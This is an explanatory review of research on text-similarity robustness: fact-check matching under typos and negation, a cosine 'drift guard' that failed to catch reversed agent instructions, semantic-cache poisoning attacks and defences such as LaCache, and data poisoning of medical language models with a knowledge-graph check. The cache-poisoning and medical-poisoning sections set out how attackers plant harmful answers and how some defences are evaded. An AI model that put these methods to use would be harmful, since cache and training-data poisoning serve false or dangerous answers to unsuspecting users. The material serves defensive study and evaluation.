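BM25 scores a fact-check by the words it shares with the post, with rare words counting more. A misspelled word adds nothing to the score, and the loss is worst when the word is a rare name that would have identified the right fact-check almost by itself. Even the light typos lowered BM25's performance by 15.2 points.

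The 35-point loss from capital letters comes from the model's vocabulary. An embedding model reads text as a sequence of words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and the vocabulary of all-distilroberta-v1 distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters. The model therefore reads "VACCINE" as a different sequence from "vaccine", and one that it saw less often in training. Models that ignore case lost nothing. Restoring normal capitalization before the search fixes the problem and takes almost no extra work.

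Sentence-t5-large performs worse on negated posts because it was trained to keep contradictory sentences apart, so adding one "not" moves a post away from its fact-check. Negation has little effect on the other models in the table because a claim and its denial have the same topic.

Insensitivity to negation is useful in claim matching, because the evidence in a fact-check bears on the denial of a claim as much as on the claim itself. Magomere and colleagues, for example, turn "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" into "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu". Both sentences should lead to the same article, since a reader of either needs to know how the death rates compare. Negating a false claim also doesn't necessarily make it true. The most natural reading of the second sentence is that Covid-19 is less deadly than flu, which is further from the truth than the original.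 A person can work out whether the evidence supports or contradicts a post, but a program that copies the verdict along with the link can't be relied on to do so. In systems that reuse stored answers, a denial must not match the original claim at all.

On CheckThat22, rewriting posts with a language model mostly did not harm matching and sometimes improved it. Magomere and colleagues compare this to query rewriting, a known way to improve searches. A language model tends to turn a messy post into complete, conventional sentences, which is also how fact-checkers write. But GPT-4o was given the fact-check while rewriting, so the rewrites may contain some of the fact-check's wording. Results were worse on FactCheckTweet, where heavy rewrites reduced the performance of all-mpnet-base-v2 by 9.2 points and sentence-t5-large by 6.1. The experiment also didn't test deliberate evasion. An attacker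 could ask for rewrites until one failed to match, which is a much harder test.

None of these edits had much effect on NV-Embed-v2 on CheckThat22. On FactCheckTweet, its score fell 13 points when GPT-4o replaced all the names, and BM25's fell 19. Magomere and colleagues suspect that changed names do more damage when the target is a long article. It is debatable whether a matcher should ignore such changes. If a post changes "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study", the old fact-check is helpful background, but someone still has to check whether Oxford published such a study.

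### What reranking recovers

Magomere and colleagues then used a reranker to reorder the first 50 results. They chose one small enough to run locally, which scored 0.918 in a preliminary comparison, while GPT-4o scored 0.919.

Reranking recovered a good part of the losses. On CheckThat22, BM25's loss from heavy typos fell from 15.0 points to 5.9. But all-distilroberta-v1 still lost 25.5 points to capitals, and sentence-t5-large lost 18.5 to a single negation. A reranker can only reorder what the search has fetched, so it cannot help if the right fact-check is in 80th place and outside the fetched results.

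Reranking also made some results worse. NV-Embed-v2 lost only 0.5 points to a single negation without the reranker, but 7.6 with it. The reranker reads both texts together, so it probably detected the contradiction and ranked the correct fact-check lower. This problem did not occur on FactCheckTweet, where the reranker could read the whole article. Magomere and colleagues suggest reranking fewer results, or none, when the targets are short and the search model is strong.

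### Three repairs and their costs

An operator who can't afford the large model can try to repair a small one. Magomere and colleagues tested three methods on all-mpnet-base-v2.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on the task itself. Here, the model was trained on 1,195 tweets paired with their fact-checks to place each tweet closer to its own fact-check than to others, including a non-matching one that BM25 had ranked highly.

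The second method trains on pairs of edited claims. It starts with two copies of the model, a fixed teacher *M* and a student *M′*. For a claim *s* and an edited version *t*, training reduces

(M(s) − M′(s))² + (M(s) − M′(t))²

The first term keeps the student's embedding of the claim unchanged, and the second moves the edited version's embedding to match it. GPT-4o's edits of the training tweets gave 11,593 pairs, and pairing different edits of the same claim raised the total to 70,954.

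Claim normalisation changes the post rather than the model. Before the search, GPT-4o rewrites the post as a plain, formal statement of the same claim. For example, the Singlish post "Wah, Biden just sign order today, cannot call 'China virus' liao" becomes a sentence in standard English about President Biden's executive order banning the term.

The next table gives MAP for edited posts from CheckThat22. The last column is for 721 new claims that were not edited for the experiment, mostly from WhatsApp tip lines that fact-checkers run.

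| Model and repair | Typos | Negation | Names replaced | Nigerian Pidgin | New claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no repair | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Trained on edited pairs | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Normalisation | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, with normalisation | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
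| All three | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| NV-Embed-v2, no repair | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Fine-tuning and normalisation work well together because they fix different problems. Fine-tuning improved the model on the whole task, raising its score on the unedited versions of the typo posts from 0.76 to 0.90, but typos still lowered the score by 13 points. Normalisation left the score on unedited posts almost unchanged, at 0.77, but removed the gap, as the same posts with typos scored 0.78. Small differences in the table mean little because there are only about 200 test tweets, so each one can change the score by about half a point.

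Training on edited pairs raised the score for Nigerian Pidgin by 15 points but the score for new claims by only one. Fine-tuning raised the score for new claims by seven points and normalisation by five, so those two methods carry over to other material much better. Even NV-Embed-v2 scored only 0.64 on the new claims, although it had just 1,261 fact-checks to search. The new posts come from another platform and period, cover other topics and are more than three times as long as the tweets. Together, these differences lowered the best model's score by about 33 points, far more than any of the six edits did.

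Fine-tuning needs posts that people have already matched with fact-checks, which take a lot of work to produce. Edited pairs take much less, because a language model writes them. Both methods change the embedding model, so the operator has to embed the whole collection of fact-checks again. Normalisation needs no training, but it requires a call to a large language model for every post, which adds delay and cost. It can also fail outright, as when GPT-4o refused to rewrite two posts with sensitive political or religious content, and false claims are often about these subjects.

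The alternative is to use the large model, NV-Embed-v2. It stores 4,096 numbers per text where the small model stores 768, so at four bytes per number, 250,000 fact-checks take up about 4 gigabytes instead of 0.8. That extra storage is minor compared with the computation needed to run a model with some 60 times as many parameters on every incoming post. A fact-checking desk that looks up a few hundred posts a day can probably manage this, and then needs few of these repairs, but a platform that screens everything its users write may not be able to.

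### Matching across languages

All of those tests were in English. Peng and colleagues organised a multilingual shared task, a competition in which research teams run their systems on the same data, and 31 teams submitted results. One track had 4,276 test posts in ten languages, each to be matched to a fact-check in the same language. In the other track, the right fact-check could be in any of 11 languages, among 272,447 claims.

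The measure was success@10, the share of posts with at least one correct fact-check among the first ten results. This measure suits a fact-checker who is willing to read ten headlines.

| System | Same language | Any language |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Multilingual embedding model, not fine-tuned | 85.9% | 63.7% |
| BM25 on English translations | 81.2% | 60.3% |

Word-based search performs fairly well when the post and the claim are in the same language. It does 21 points worse when they can be in different languages, even with everything translated into English. A translation uses one of several possible wordings, which may not be the one in the fact-check.

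Complex systems had no clear advantage. In the first track, one team reached 93.8% with a single fine-tuned embedding model and no reranker, while another reached 93.7% with six search models and six rerankers. Translating everything into English first worked about as well as using a multilingual model on the original texts. Many of the leading teams fine-tuned with difficult wrong answers, the method that had helped Magomere and colleagues.

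Peng and colleagues conclude that languages missing from the training data remain a big challenge, because scores for Polish and Turkish were generally lower, but the evidence is thin. The best team scored 92.6% on Polish and 94.8% on Turkish, compared with 92.6% on Portuguese and 91.6% on English, which were both in the training data. The multilingual model that was not fine-tuned also scored lowest on Polish, so the Polish posts may be harder. The number of claims to search probably matters too. English had 145,287, while Malay had 686, and several teams got every Malay post right.

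The cross-language result depends heavily on Hindi posts with English fact-checks, which make up 2,337 of the 5,322 test pairs. The 96% figure is also odd, because in a sample of 100 pairs from the original data, about 15% of the matches depended on a picture or video, which a text search cannot use. A system that still finds 96% must sometimes succeed because the right fact-check is on the same topic as the post and ten guesses are enough to include it.

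More importantly for automatic labeling, every post in the competition had a matching fact-check. The scores therefore don't penalize a system that would return ten irrelevant results for a post no fact-checker has covered. Most posts on a real platform are of this kind, and without a false positive rate, the scores can't be used to estimate how many of them would be labeled by mistake.

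## Reversed statements and wrong cached answers that pass a similarity threshold

Some programs approve an edited instruction, or send a user a stored answer, whenever the cosine similarity of two texts passes a fixed threshold. Treating a statement and its denial alike does little harm in a search for fact-checks, but it can lead these programs to approve an edit that reverses an instruction or to send a user the answer to a different question.

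### A gate that approved everything

An agent system that rewrites instructions needs a way to check that each new version keeps the original meaning. Frias audited a "drift guard" that does this in a working system. The guard computes drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two versions and raises an alarm when drift exceeds 0.4, or equivalently when similarity falls below 0.60.

The guard flagged none of the 71 rewrites tested, of which 56 changed the meaning and 15 preserved it. Cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997 for the rewrites that changed the meaning and from 0.869 to 0.993 for those that preserved it. One instruction said to withhold a study drug from any participant who reported chest tightness. Changing "withhold" to "administer" gave a cosine of 0.96.

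A stricter threshold hardly helps because the two ranges nearly coincide. Frias measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of altered instructions caught and the share of faithful ones passed. Random guessing would score 0.5, and balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.58, even with the threshold tuned on the test data.

The guard did worse on changed quantities and on "must" changed to "should" than it did on negations. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite has a higher cosine similarity to the original than a randomly chosen altered one. It is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 0 for one that always ranks the two backwards. For negations it was about 0.44 in both sets of tests. For "must" changed to "should", it was 0.00 in one set and 0.125 in the other, and for changed quantities it was 0.16 and 0.07. These edits are so small that the altered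 text almost always scored closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did.

Standard components had similar problems. At its default threshold, the LlamaIndex evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. In 20% to 90% of cases, LangChain's redundancy filter discarded a document that disagreed with the one it kept. Frias also checked the test suites of four components and found no test with two texts that share their wording but disagree, which is probably why nobody had noticed these problems.

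### What an unmatched comparison measures

Frias's first comparison seemed to show that embeddings don't capture negation. It tested 20 statements, each with a natural reversal and a complete restatement, on nine embedding configurations built from seven models. In all 180 cases, the restatement moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal did.

But the comparison varied two things at once. The reversals kept most of the original words and the restatements kept almost none, so a score that followed wording alone would have given the same result. To separate the two, Frias wrote four variants of every statement. This invented example shows the design for the instruction "Back up the database before the upgrade":

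| | Most words kept | Few words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | Back up the database before you upgrade | Save a copy of all records, then install the new version |
| Opposite instruction | Do not back up the database before the upgrade | Install the new version without saving any records first |

Comparisons are fair within a column, where the reversal and the restatement share about the same number of words with the original. Frias made 36 such comparisons, across nine configurations, two tasks and two levels of overlap. In 29 of them, the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement did. Each of the 36 is an average over ten statements, whereas the 180 were single statements, so the change of direction is meaningful but the sizes of the two counts are not comparable.

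The AUROC changed in the same way. In the unmatched comparison, it was exactly 0 for 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 for the rest. In the matched design, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. On only the pairs with heavy overlap, the two strongest models distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, while the drift guard's configuration stayed near 0.5.

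Frias had treated the 180 out of 180 as a headline finding but dropped that reading after an adversarial review of the audit's claims. The matched result is also limited. Each cell has only ten pairs, so most of the individual scores are compatible with chance. In addition, one person labelled all the pairs, and a single model generated the texts.

The matched comparison shows that some embeddings record the difference between an instruction and its opposite. The unmatched comparison shows what happens in practice, where people edit instructions without matching the word overlap.

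### Why moving the threshold fails

Even with a good model, the best threshold depends on how many words the two texts share. It differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between close and distant pairs, with a median of 0.26, and the gate cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair. Frias tested five thresholds in current use, from 0.30 to 0.95, with all nine configurations on both tasks. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, with a median of 0.525.

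An obvious fix is to have the gate also consider word overlap. Frias fitted such a gate on the four-variant texts and tried it on two sets of drift-guard tests. It reached 0.75 on the first set and 0.53 on the second, which came from a separate writing session. Faithful rewrites shared between 11% and 50% of their words with the original in the first set and between 6% and 79% in the second, so the relation between wording and meaning that the gate relied on had changed. Switching to the strongest embedding model gave 0.49 and 0.43. An entailment model had an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set but 0.53 on the second.

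Frias concludes that a cosine threshold checks wording, and that an operator who needs agreement in meaning should not rely on it alone at any setting. The alternatives are to have a model read both texts, but only for the kinds of change it has been shown to catch, or to use the gate only for decisions about wording. Frias has not tested either in a working system. The drop from 0.75 to 0.53 is probably the most useful result for operators, since a team that tested the repaired gate only on its own examples would have thought it worked.

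### Re-weighting embeddings to register negation

Cao had tested negation in 2025 without matching the overlap. Besides the headline about polar bears, the study used a standard collection of sentence pairs rated by people. A simple tool negated the first sentence of each pair rated near-equivalent, and the embedding model had to place the original sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. Eight recent models did so 77% of the time on average.

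That looks hard to reconcile with Frias's 180 failures out of 180. The likely explanation is that the paraphrases in Cao's collection often share several words with the original, like the two polar bear headlines, while Frias's restatements shared almost none. Cao's negated sentences kept nearly every word, so the 77% probably understates how well the models represent negation.

Cao's remedy is a small adapter that leaves the model alone and re-weights the numbers in its embeddings. A cosine is a sum with one term for each position in the list. For a text, its paraphrase and its negation, the adapter takes each position's term in the cosine with the paraphrase and subtracts its term in the cosine with the negation. The average of this difference over many examples, v, shows how much a position helps to favour paraphrases. After scaling so that the largest v is 1, the adapter gives position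 *k* the weight

w(k) = exp(a · v(k)) ÷ the sum of exp(a · v) over all positions

The constant *a* sets the strength. With *a* = 2, the most helpful position counts about 7.4 times as much as one with v = 0.

The adapter raised the average score from 77.3% to 81.9%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by only about one percentage point. On a harder test, where the model has to find the true paraphrase among three candidates full of negations and antonyms, weights learned from 200 examples raised the score from 59% to 74%. Weights learned from simple negations raised it by only 2.4 points, so the adapter has to be trained on the kind of negation it will handle in use. This is a problem for a gate because its operator seldom knows what the next edit will look like. Cao's tests also measure whether the model can pick the closer text, which is easier than finding one threshold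 that works for every pair.

Other work supports the premise that embeddings contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that embed pictures and text together, and subtracted the embedding of a concept from the embedding of "not" plus the concept. The difference was about 31% as long as the embedding itself and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, so the models record negation, but the usual comparison makes poor use of it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses more computation to train the embedding model further, on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. Hedging is relevant here because the drift guard performed worst on edits that changed "must" to "should".

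### Stored answers for similar questions

A semantic cache saves money by reusing answers. When a question arrives, the system embeds it and looks for an earlier question whose cosine similarity to it is above the threshold. If it finds one, it returns the stored answer without running the language model. Otherwise the model answers, and the cache stores the new answer with the question's embedding. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* cites estimates that about a third of web searches and chat requests repeat or resemble earlier ones, so the savings can be large.

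A wrong cached answer reaches the user without any further check. With a poisoned knowledge base, by contrast, a language model reads the retrieved passages first and may disregard a false one.

Semantic caches often return wrong answers even without an attacker. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription", which have similar embeddings but need different answers. On their two main benchmarks, with about 210,000 requests in all, a cache with a loose threshold answered 11% to 34% of requests incorrectly. The true rates are lower, because the benchmarks' labels proved unreliable for very similar questions when people checked them blind.

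A second model can reduce these errors by checking borderline matches before the user sees the answer. A perfect checker would raise the share of requests the cache answers by 20 to 28 percentage points at the same error rate. An ordinary cross-encoder raised it by 0.9 to 3.1 points on chat requests and made the cache worse on search queries. Xin and Abouelseoud then trained the cross-encoder on borderline pairs from each data set. The trained version beat a fixed threshold at all 18 settings they compared, but training hurt performance on several years of customer-support messages because the share of correct matches drifted over time.

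A checker can also rank pairs well but be poor at deciding which matches to accept. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* measured how precise a cache remains as it answers a growing share of questions. A perfect system would score about 0.81 in this test, where fewer than half the questions had a correct match. The best embedding model scored 0.445 alone, and none of ten rerankers improved on it. The two rerankers trained on yes-or-no decisions scored only 0.29 and 0.17, although they had ranked pairs well and such training should give a reranker a usable cut-off. Comparable rerankers trained only to rank scored 0.35 and 0.33.

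### Keys that behave like fuzzy hashes

An attacker can produce wrong matches on purpose. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) argues that this weakness comes from the design of the cache keys. A key has to stay nearly the same when someone rewords a question, or the cache would save nothing, so it works like a fuzzy hash, which changes only slightly when the text changes slightly. An attacker can therefore adjust a text step by step and check whether each change brings its key closer to the target, which is impossible with a cryptographic hash.

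They also prove that if the cache returns a stored answer for a share *h* of questions, and that answer would be right for a share *c*, then the fraction of returned answers that are wrong is at least 1 − c/h. For example, if an answer is right for 2% of questions but the cache returns it for 3%, then at least a third of the times it is returned, it is wrong.

The inequality is correct but rather weak. It implies only that a cache that returns an answer too often must sometimes be wrong, and it gives no information when *h* is smaller than *c*. The hash argument is more persuasive, though it doesn't prove that every key that tolerates rewording must collide. An ideal key would depend only on the correct answer. Embedding models are far from producing such keys, so the caches people use today do face a conflict between tolerating rewording and avoiding collisions.

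### The conditions behind the 86%

Without touching the cache's storage directly, the attacker sends the system a prompt that leads it to produce a harmful response. The cache stores that response under a key close to the key of an unrelated, innocent question. The next person who asks the innocent question gets the harmful response.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that about 86% of innocent questions matched a planted entry, averaged across a cache that stores answers (86.9%) and one that stores a language model's intermediate calculations (85.8%). The response also did what the attacker wanted for 81% and 83% of all the questions, respectively. Without the adjusted text, none of the innocent questions matched a planted entry.

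The test conditions favoured the attacker. All users shared one cache, and its similarity threshold was 0.8. The test used only 50 innocent questions, taken from Natural Questions. The attacker prepared a collision for each question in advance, and the test then sent exactly that question. The 86% therefore does not show how often the attack would work on a user who phrased the question differently. This version of the attack also requires repeated trials on the target system, which are slow and conspicuous. A version that does most of its searching on a different embedding model reached 83% and 80%.

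Other conditions were harder for the attacker, who could not see the cache's embedding model or its threshold. The attack also worked on commercial services, with success rates of 81% on AWS Bedrock and 88% on Microsoft's Azure.

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 reduced the attack's success rate only gradually. Another defense adds a secret string to every question before embedding it, so that the attacker can't predict the keys. This reduced the success rate by at most 21 percentage points on the cache that stores answers. A separate cache for each user stops one user from planting answers for another, whatever the wording, but each cache then receives far fewer repeated questions, which removes much of the saving.

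### Comparing the openings of two answers

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the shared cache and adds a second comparison. An attacker controls the text of the planted question but has much less control over how a language model answers the innocent one. When a question matches a stored one, LaCache therefore has a model write the first 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of a fresh answer. The cache returns the stored answer only if its opening is similar enough to the fresh one. With the main pair of models, the similarity thresholds were 0.80 for the questions and 0.70 for the openings.

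The share of planted answers that the cache would return fell from 80% to zero against the attack from January, and from 95% to 1% against another attack that wraps the target question in an instruction to give a false reply. The cache still matched 93% of honest rewordings. The extra check took 69 milliseconds per question when a small model wrote the opening, and LaCache kept 73% to 97% of an ordinary cache's savings in the cost estimates.

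Liang and colleagues also prove that LaCache detects collisions with high probability if the planted answer differs substantially from the genuine one and the difference shows in the opening. An attacker can violate the second condition by getting the model to answer correctly first and then add the false statement. When Liang and colleagues tried this, 17% of all attempts succeeded, though in 29 of the 34 successes the user would have read the correct answer first, and the false statement often contradicted it.

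For false claims, the first assumption is the greater weakness. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover subtle misinformation, but judging by their own figures, it appears to miss fairly blatant misinformation too. For a question about the capital of Australia, the opening of the planted answer, "The capital of Australia is Sydney", had a similarity of 0.824 to the genuine answer. A planted answer that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level scored 0.827. Both scores are well above 0.70, so the check would let the answers through. Honest answers scored 0.969 and 0.952 in the same examples. A stricter threshold could separate these cases, but it would also reject more honest rewordings. The drift guard has the same problem, because a false answer can keep almost every word of the true one.

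### What the embedding still holds

In *Similarity Is Not Validity* (September 2026), Zhang, Yao and colleagues, including several of the January authors, tested LaCache on fluent attacks that plant short wrong answers to factual questions. LaCache blocked fewer than 40% of the planted entries when every defence was set to reject about 5% of good matches.

They call a match valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question, including its constraints. An extra constraint can change the right answer while hardly moving the embedding, so valid and invalid matches overlap in similarity. On the benchmarks that Xin and Abouelseoud had found to be unreliably labelled, only 15.8% of matches above a cosine of 0.90 were valid for chat requests and 14.2% for search queries. These figures are low partly because the embedding model belongs to the family that gives even unrelated sentences a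 cosine of 0.6 or more.

A better formula than cosine might still separate the two groups if the embeddings contain the necessary information. Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained classifiers on two kinds of attack and tested them on a third, again allowing 5% false positives. A classifier given only the embeddings of the stored and new questions blocked 61.5% of the poisoned matches. Adding the stored answer's embedding raised this to 76.3%. A classifier using three simple measurements from the texts blocked 96.7%.

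They conclude that the question embeddings have lost information that the text still contains. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a classifier can fail to extract information that is there, and Frias's strongest models did separate reversals from paraphrases fairly well. However, the 61.5% may overstate the classifier's ability. Its AUROC was only 0.57, barely better than chance, when it had to tell successful attacks from attempts that failed to produce a false answer. It may have learned what an attack looks like but very little about whether the stored answer was right. Either way, a defence should go back to the text instead of relying on the embeddings.

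Their own defence does this by deleting parts of the stored question. A planted question usually rewords the target question and adds something that steers the answer, so removing the addition brings the rest closer to the innocent question. In one example, deleting a year the attacker had inserted raised the cosine similarity from 0.974 to 0.996. Deleting part of an honest paraphrase normally lowers the similarity.

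Harmless additions can also trigger the first check. For example, deleting "Please tell me" from an honest question raised its cosine similarity from 0.939 to 0.986. A second check therefore tests whether the deleted words influenced the stored answer, for instance by appearing in it. The cache rejects a match only if both checks flag it. The system embeds the shortened versions when it stores the question, so checking a later match takes only quick arithmetic.

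The table shows the share of poisoned entries that each defence blocked:

| Defence | Fluent rewrites | Wrong answer added to the question | January attack | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cosine threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | none |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 108.5 ms |
| Entailment in both directions | 68.5% | 67.5% | 87.8% | not reported |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
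| Deletion and answer check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.02 ms |

The entries that the deletion check missed seldom did harm, because additions that blended more thoroughly into the question were also less likely to change the answer. The check cut the full attack's success rates from 30%, 80% and 92% to 0.6%, 2.6% and 1.4%. An attacker who knew the exact question and tuned the text against the defence still succeeded in 8.7% of cases. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also designed the fluent-rewrite attack themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

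The method depends on finding added text to delete, and an ordinary wrong match often has none. For example, the stored question about cancelling a subscription has no added text, yet it is the wrong match for a question about pausing one. On search queries, the defence rejected 3.5% of all matches and 5.0% of the valid ones. Since 14.2% of the matches were valid, these figures imply that it rejected only about 3% of the invalid ones. The same calculation for chat requests gives about 35%. An operator who installs this defence against poisoning would still need something else, such as Xin and Abouelseoud's trained checker, to catch wrong answers that no attacker planted.

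## Checking a claim against evidence instead of a list of known falsehoods

A fact-check database can't help with a false claim that nobody has checked yet, however well the system recognizes paraphrases. A program can instead compare the claim with evidence about its subject, which doesn't require anyone to have seen the falsehood before. Wording still matters, because the program has to work out what the claim means before it can look for evidence.

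### Poisoned medical models

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, January 2025) tests such a check on the output of poisoned language models. The team used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles, for under $100 per 50,000, and mixed them into the Pile, a public collection of training text. They trained models with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters on the mixture, and people reviewed the models' answers for harmful medical content.

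The false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text in the first experiments. The smallest share that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%, in a 4-billion-parameter model. That model trained on about 105 billion tokens, so 0.001% is roughly a million tokens, or 1,700 articles. The technology site TechSpot reported that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information with this share of false articles. An unpoisoned model of this size also makes mistakes, so the poisoning accounts for only part of the 7%. Five standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones.

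The poisoned models were small ones that the researchers had trained themselves, but NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, describes the targets as popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

Alber and colleagues tried three ways to repair a poisoned model, and none significantly reduced the harm. They told the model to follow the best medical evidence, added a relevant abstract from PubMed (the main index of medical research) to its prompt, and trained it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. They point out that their models had no training in following instructions or using extra context, so retrieving abstracts might help a commercial model more.

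### Reducing a passage to triples

The defence that did work leaves the model alone and checks what it writes. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "aspirin / may treat / fever". The graph, called BIOS, is the work of an algorithm that extracted medical concepts and relations from PubMed. Alber and colleagues dropped the synonyms and kept 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. The check has four steps:

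1. GPT-4 reads a passage and lists its medical statements as triples. Its instructions tell it to leave out vague terms such as "a medication".
2. An embedding model trained on PubMed searches finds the concepts and relations in the graph that are closest to each part of the triple. If one of them is an exact match, the program discards the looser matches.
3. The program looks up the resulting triple. If the graph contains it, the statement counts as true, and otherwise as false.
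4. If the original relation contained a negation, the program reverses the result.

The last step is there because the embedding model tended to match negative relations to their positive counterparts, a weakness it shares with similarity gates and caches. Alber and colleagues give the example of "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" (a stroke caused by bleeding, which aspirin can make worse). The table adds an invented false claim and a paraphrase of it.

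| Text | Triple from the text | Triple in the graph's terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke | aspirin / treats / hemorrhagic stroke | aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke | not in the graph: flagged |
| Patients with bleeding in the brain recover faster on acetylsalicylic acid | acetylsalicylic acid / speeds recovery from / bleeding in the brain | aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke | not in the graph: flagged |
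| Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke | aspirin / does not treat / hemorrhagic stroke | aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke | not in the graph, then reversed: accepted |

The claim and its paraphrase share no words but reduce to the same triple, while the reversal gets the opposite result. The word-overlap and embedding thresholds could not both match the paraphrase to the claim and tell the reversal apart from it.

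A paraphrased false claim can fail the check even if the embedding model maps it to the wrong concept. If the model matched "bleeding in the brain" to a neighbouring concept, such as a brain injury, the triple would be different, but the graph probably wouldn't contain that one either. The 21,706 concepts form about 471 million possible ordered pairs, and the graph has triples for fewer than 0.1% of them, so almost any false claim will map to a triple that isn't in the graph, however it is worded.

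Unfortunately, so do many true statements.

### The false alarms behind a recall of 92%

The check had a recall of 0.919 and a precision of 0.803 on passages the language models generated. Precision is the share of flagged passages that were harmful. For single triples, recall was 0.813 and precision was 0.797. Recall is probably higher for passages because one bad triple is enough to flag a whole passage.

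Alber and colleagues also report that the check classified 78.1% of passages correctly. Together with its recall and precision, this implies that about 715 of every 1,000 test passages were harmful. The check flagged 657 of those 715, but it also flagged 161 of the 285 harmless passages, a false alarm rate of about 56%.

The precision looks good only because most of the test passages were harmful. The check scored 0.857 on F1, the study's summary measure, which combines precision and recall. A program that flagged every passage would have scored about 0.83 on the same mix.

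If only 7% of a chatbot's answers were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, roughly nine in ten warnings would be wrong, and it would be hard to get a doctor to keep reading them.

The method also costs more to run than NYU Langone suggests. The hospital calls it easy to deploy on consumer hardware, which may be true of the graph lookup, but the tested version sends every passage to GPT-4 for extraction.

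### Where triples go wrong

The lookup itself rarely fails. When Alber and colleagues took true triples from the graph and scrambled them to make false ones, the program classified 99.4% correctly. With triples that GPT-4 had extracted from real passages, it classified 72.4% correctly, and manual extraction raised this only to 77.8%. Extraction errors therefore explain part of the gap, but most of it remains when people do the extraction.

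Much of the rest probably comes from true statements that are missing from the graph. The researchers also tried the UMLS, a medical vocabulary maintained by the US National Institutes of Health. Checking against it confirmed only about 11% of true relationships, and it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. Its recall on passages was 0.945, higher than that of BIOS, because a graph with very few facts flags nearly everything.

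The negation rule makes these gaps more dangerous. Suppose two drugs interact badly, but the graph lacks the interaction. The program flags a true warning about it but passes the false claim that the two drugs do not interact, because it fails to find the triple and then reverses the result. Someone trying to get a false claim past the check should therefore succeed more often with a denial.

A triple also can't record a dose, a patient group or a degree of certainty. "Aspirin treats fever in toddlers" reduces to "aspirin / may treat / fever", which is true in general. But doctors avoid giving aspirin to young children because it can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. Hedges are lost too. "One small trial hints that this drug may help" and "This drug is a proven cure" can both become "may treat", so the check would flag an honest report of an uncertain finding and could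 pass an exaggeration about an established drug. Claim normalisation carries a similar risk, but a normalised claim can keep its conditions because it is still a sentence.

Vague falsehoods may never be checked against the graph. GPT-4 is instructed to return an empty list if it finds no specific relationship, which leaves the program with nothing to look up. A passage that recommends stopping "your usual medication" before surgery could be harmful yet contain no triples.

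Most subjects have no suitable graph. Alber and colleagues found that even in medicine, most published graphs cover genomics and similar basic science and contain little that doctors would use. A graph of political claims or current events would need constant updating, and somebody would have to decide which disputed statements belong in it. Medical graphs also become outdated. The literature behind BIOS, for example, includes treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

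### Asking a language model for a verdict

A language model can verify a claim without a graph. It reads the claim, usually with some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes it. This keeps the doses and hedges, but the verdict may depend on the claim's wording.

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, using claims from scientific papers. Each claim came with a table or figure that supports it and an altered version of that table or figure that refutes it, so a model can't do well on both by reacting to the claim alone. A language model rewrote the claims in five ways: with corrected grammar, more fluently, in the style of a particular conference, more persuasively for reviewers, or more cautiously. In two further conditions it inserted a single word, such as "approximately" or "noteworthy". Eleven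 open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, judged 788 pairs. Each model judged every claim ten times, and the share of "supported" answers determined its verdict, with a cut-off at one half.

Between 2.4% and 16.8% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, the style and the evidence. The table shows four of the models. Each cell in the last two columns lists the share of verdicts that changed with supporting evidence, then the share that changed with refuting evidence.

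| Model | Both verdicts right, original wording | Changed after grammar correction | Changed after cautious rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.0% | 2.9% / 5.7% | 4.2% / 11.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 61.7% | 6.0% / 7.0% | 9.0% / 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 25.9% | 10.9% / 12.3% | 15.4% / 15.3% |
| InternVL3 2B | 4.1% | 5.5% / 7.4% | 4.7% / 7.7% |

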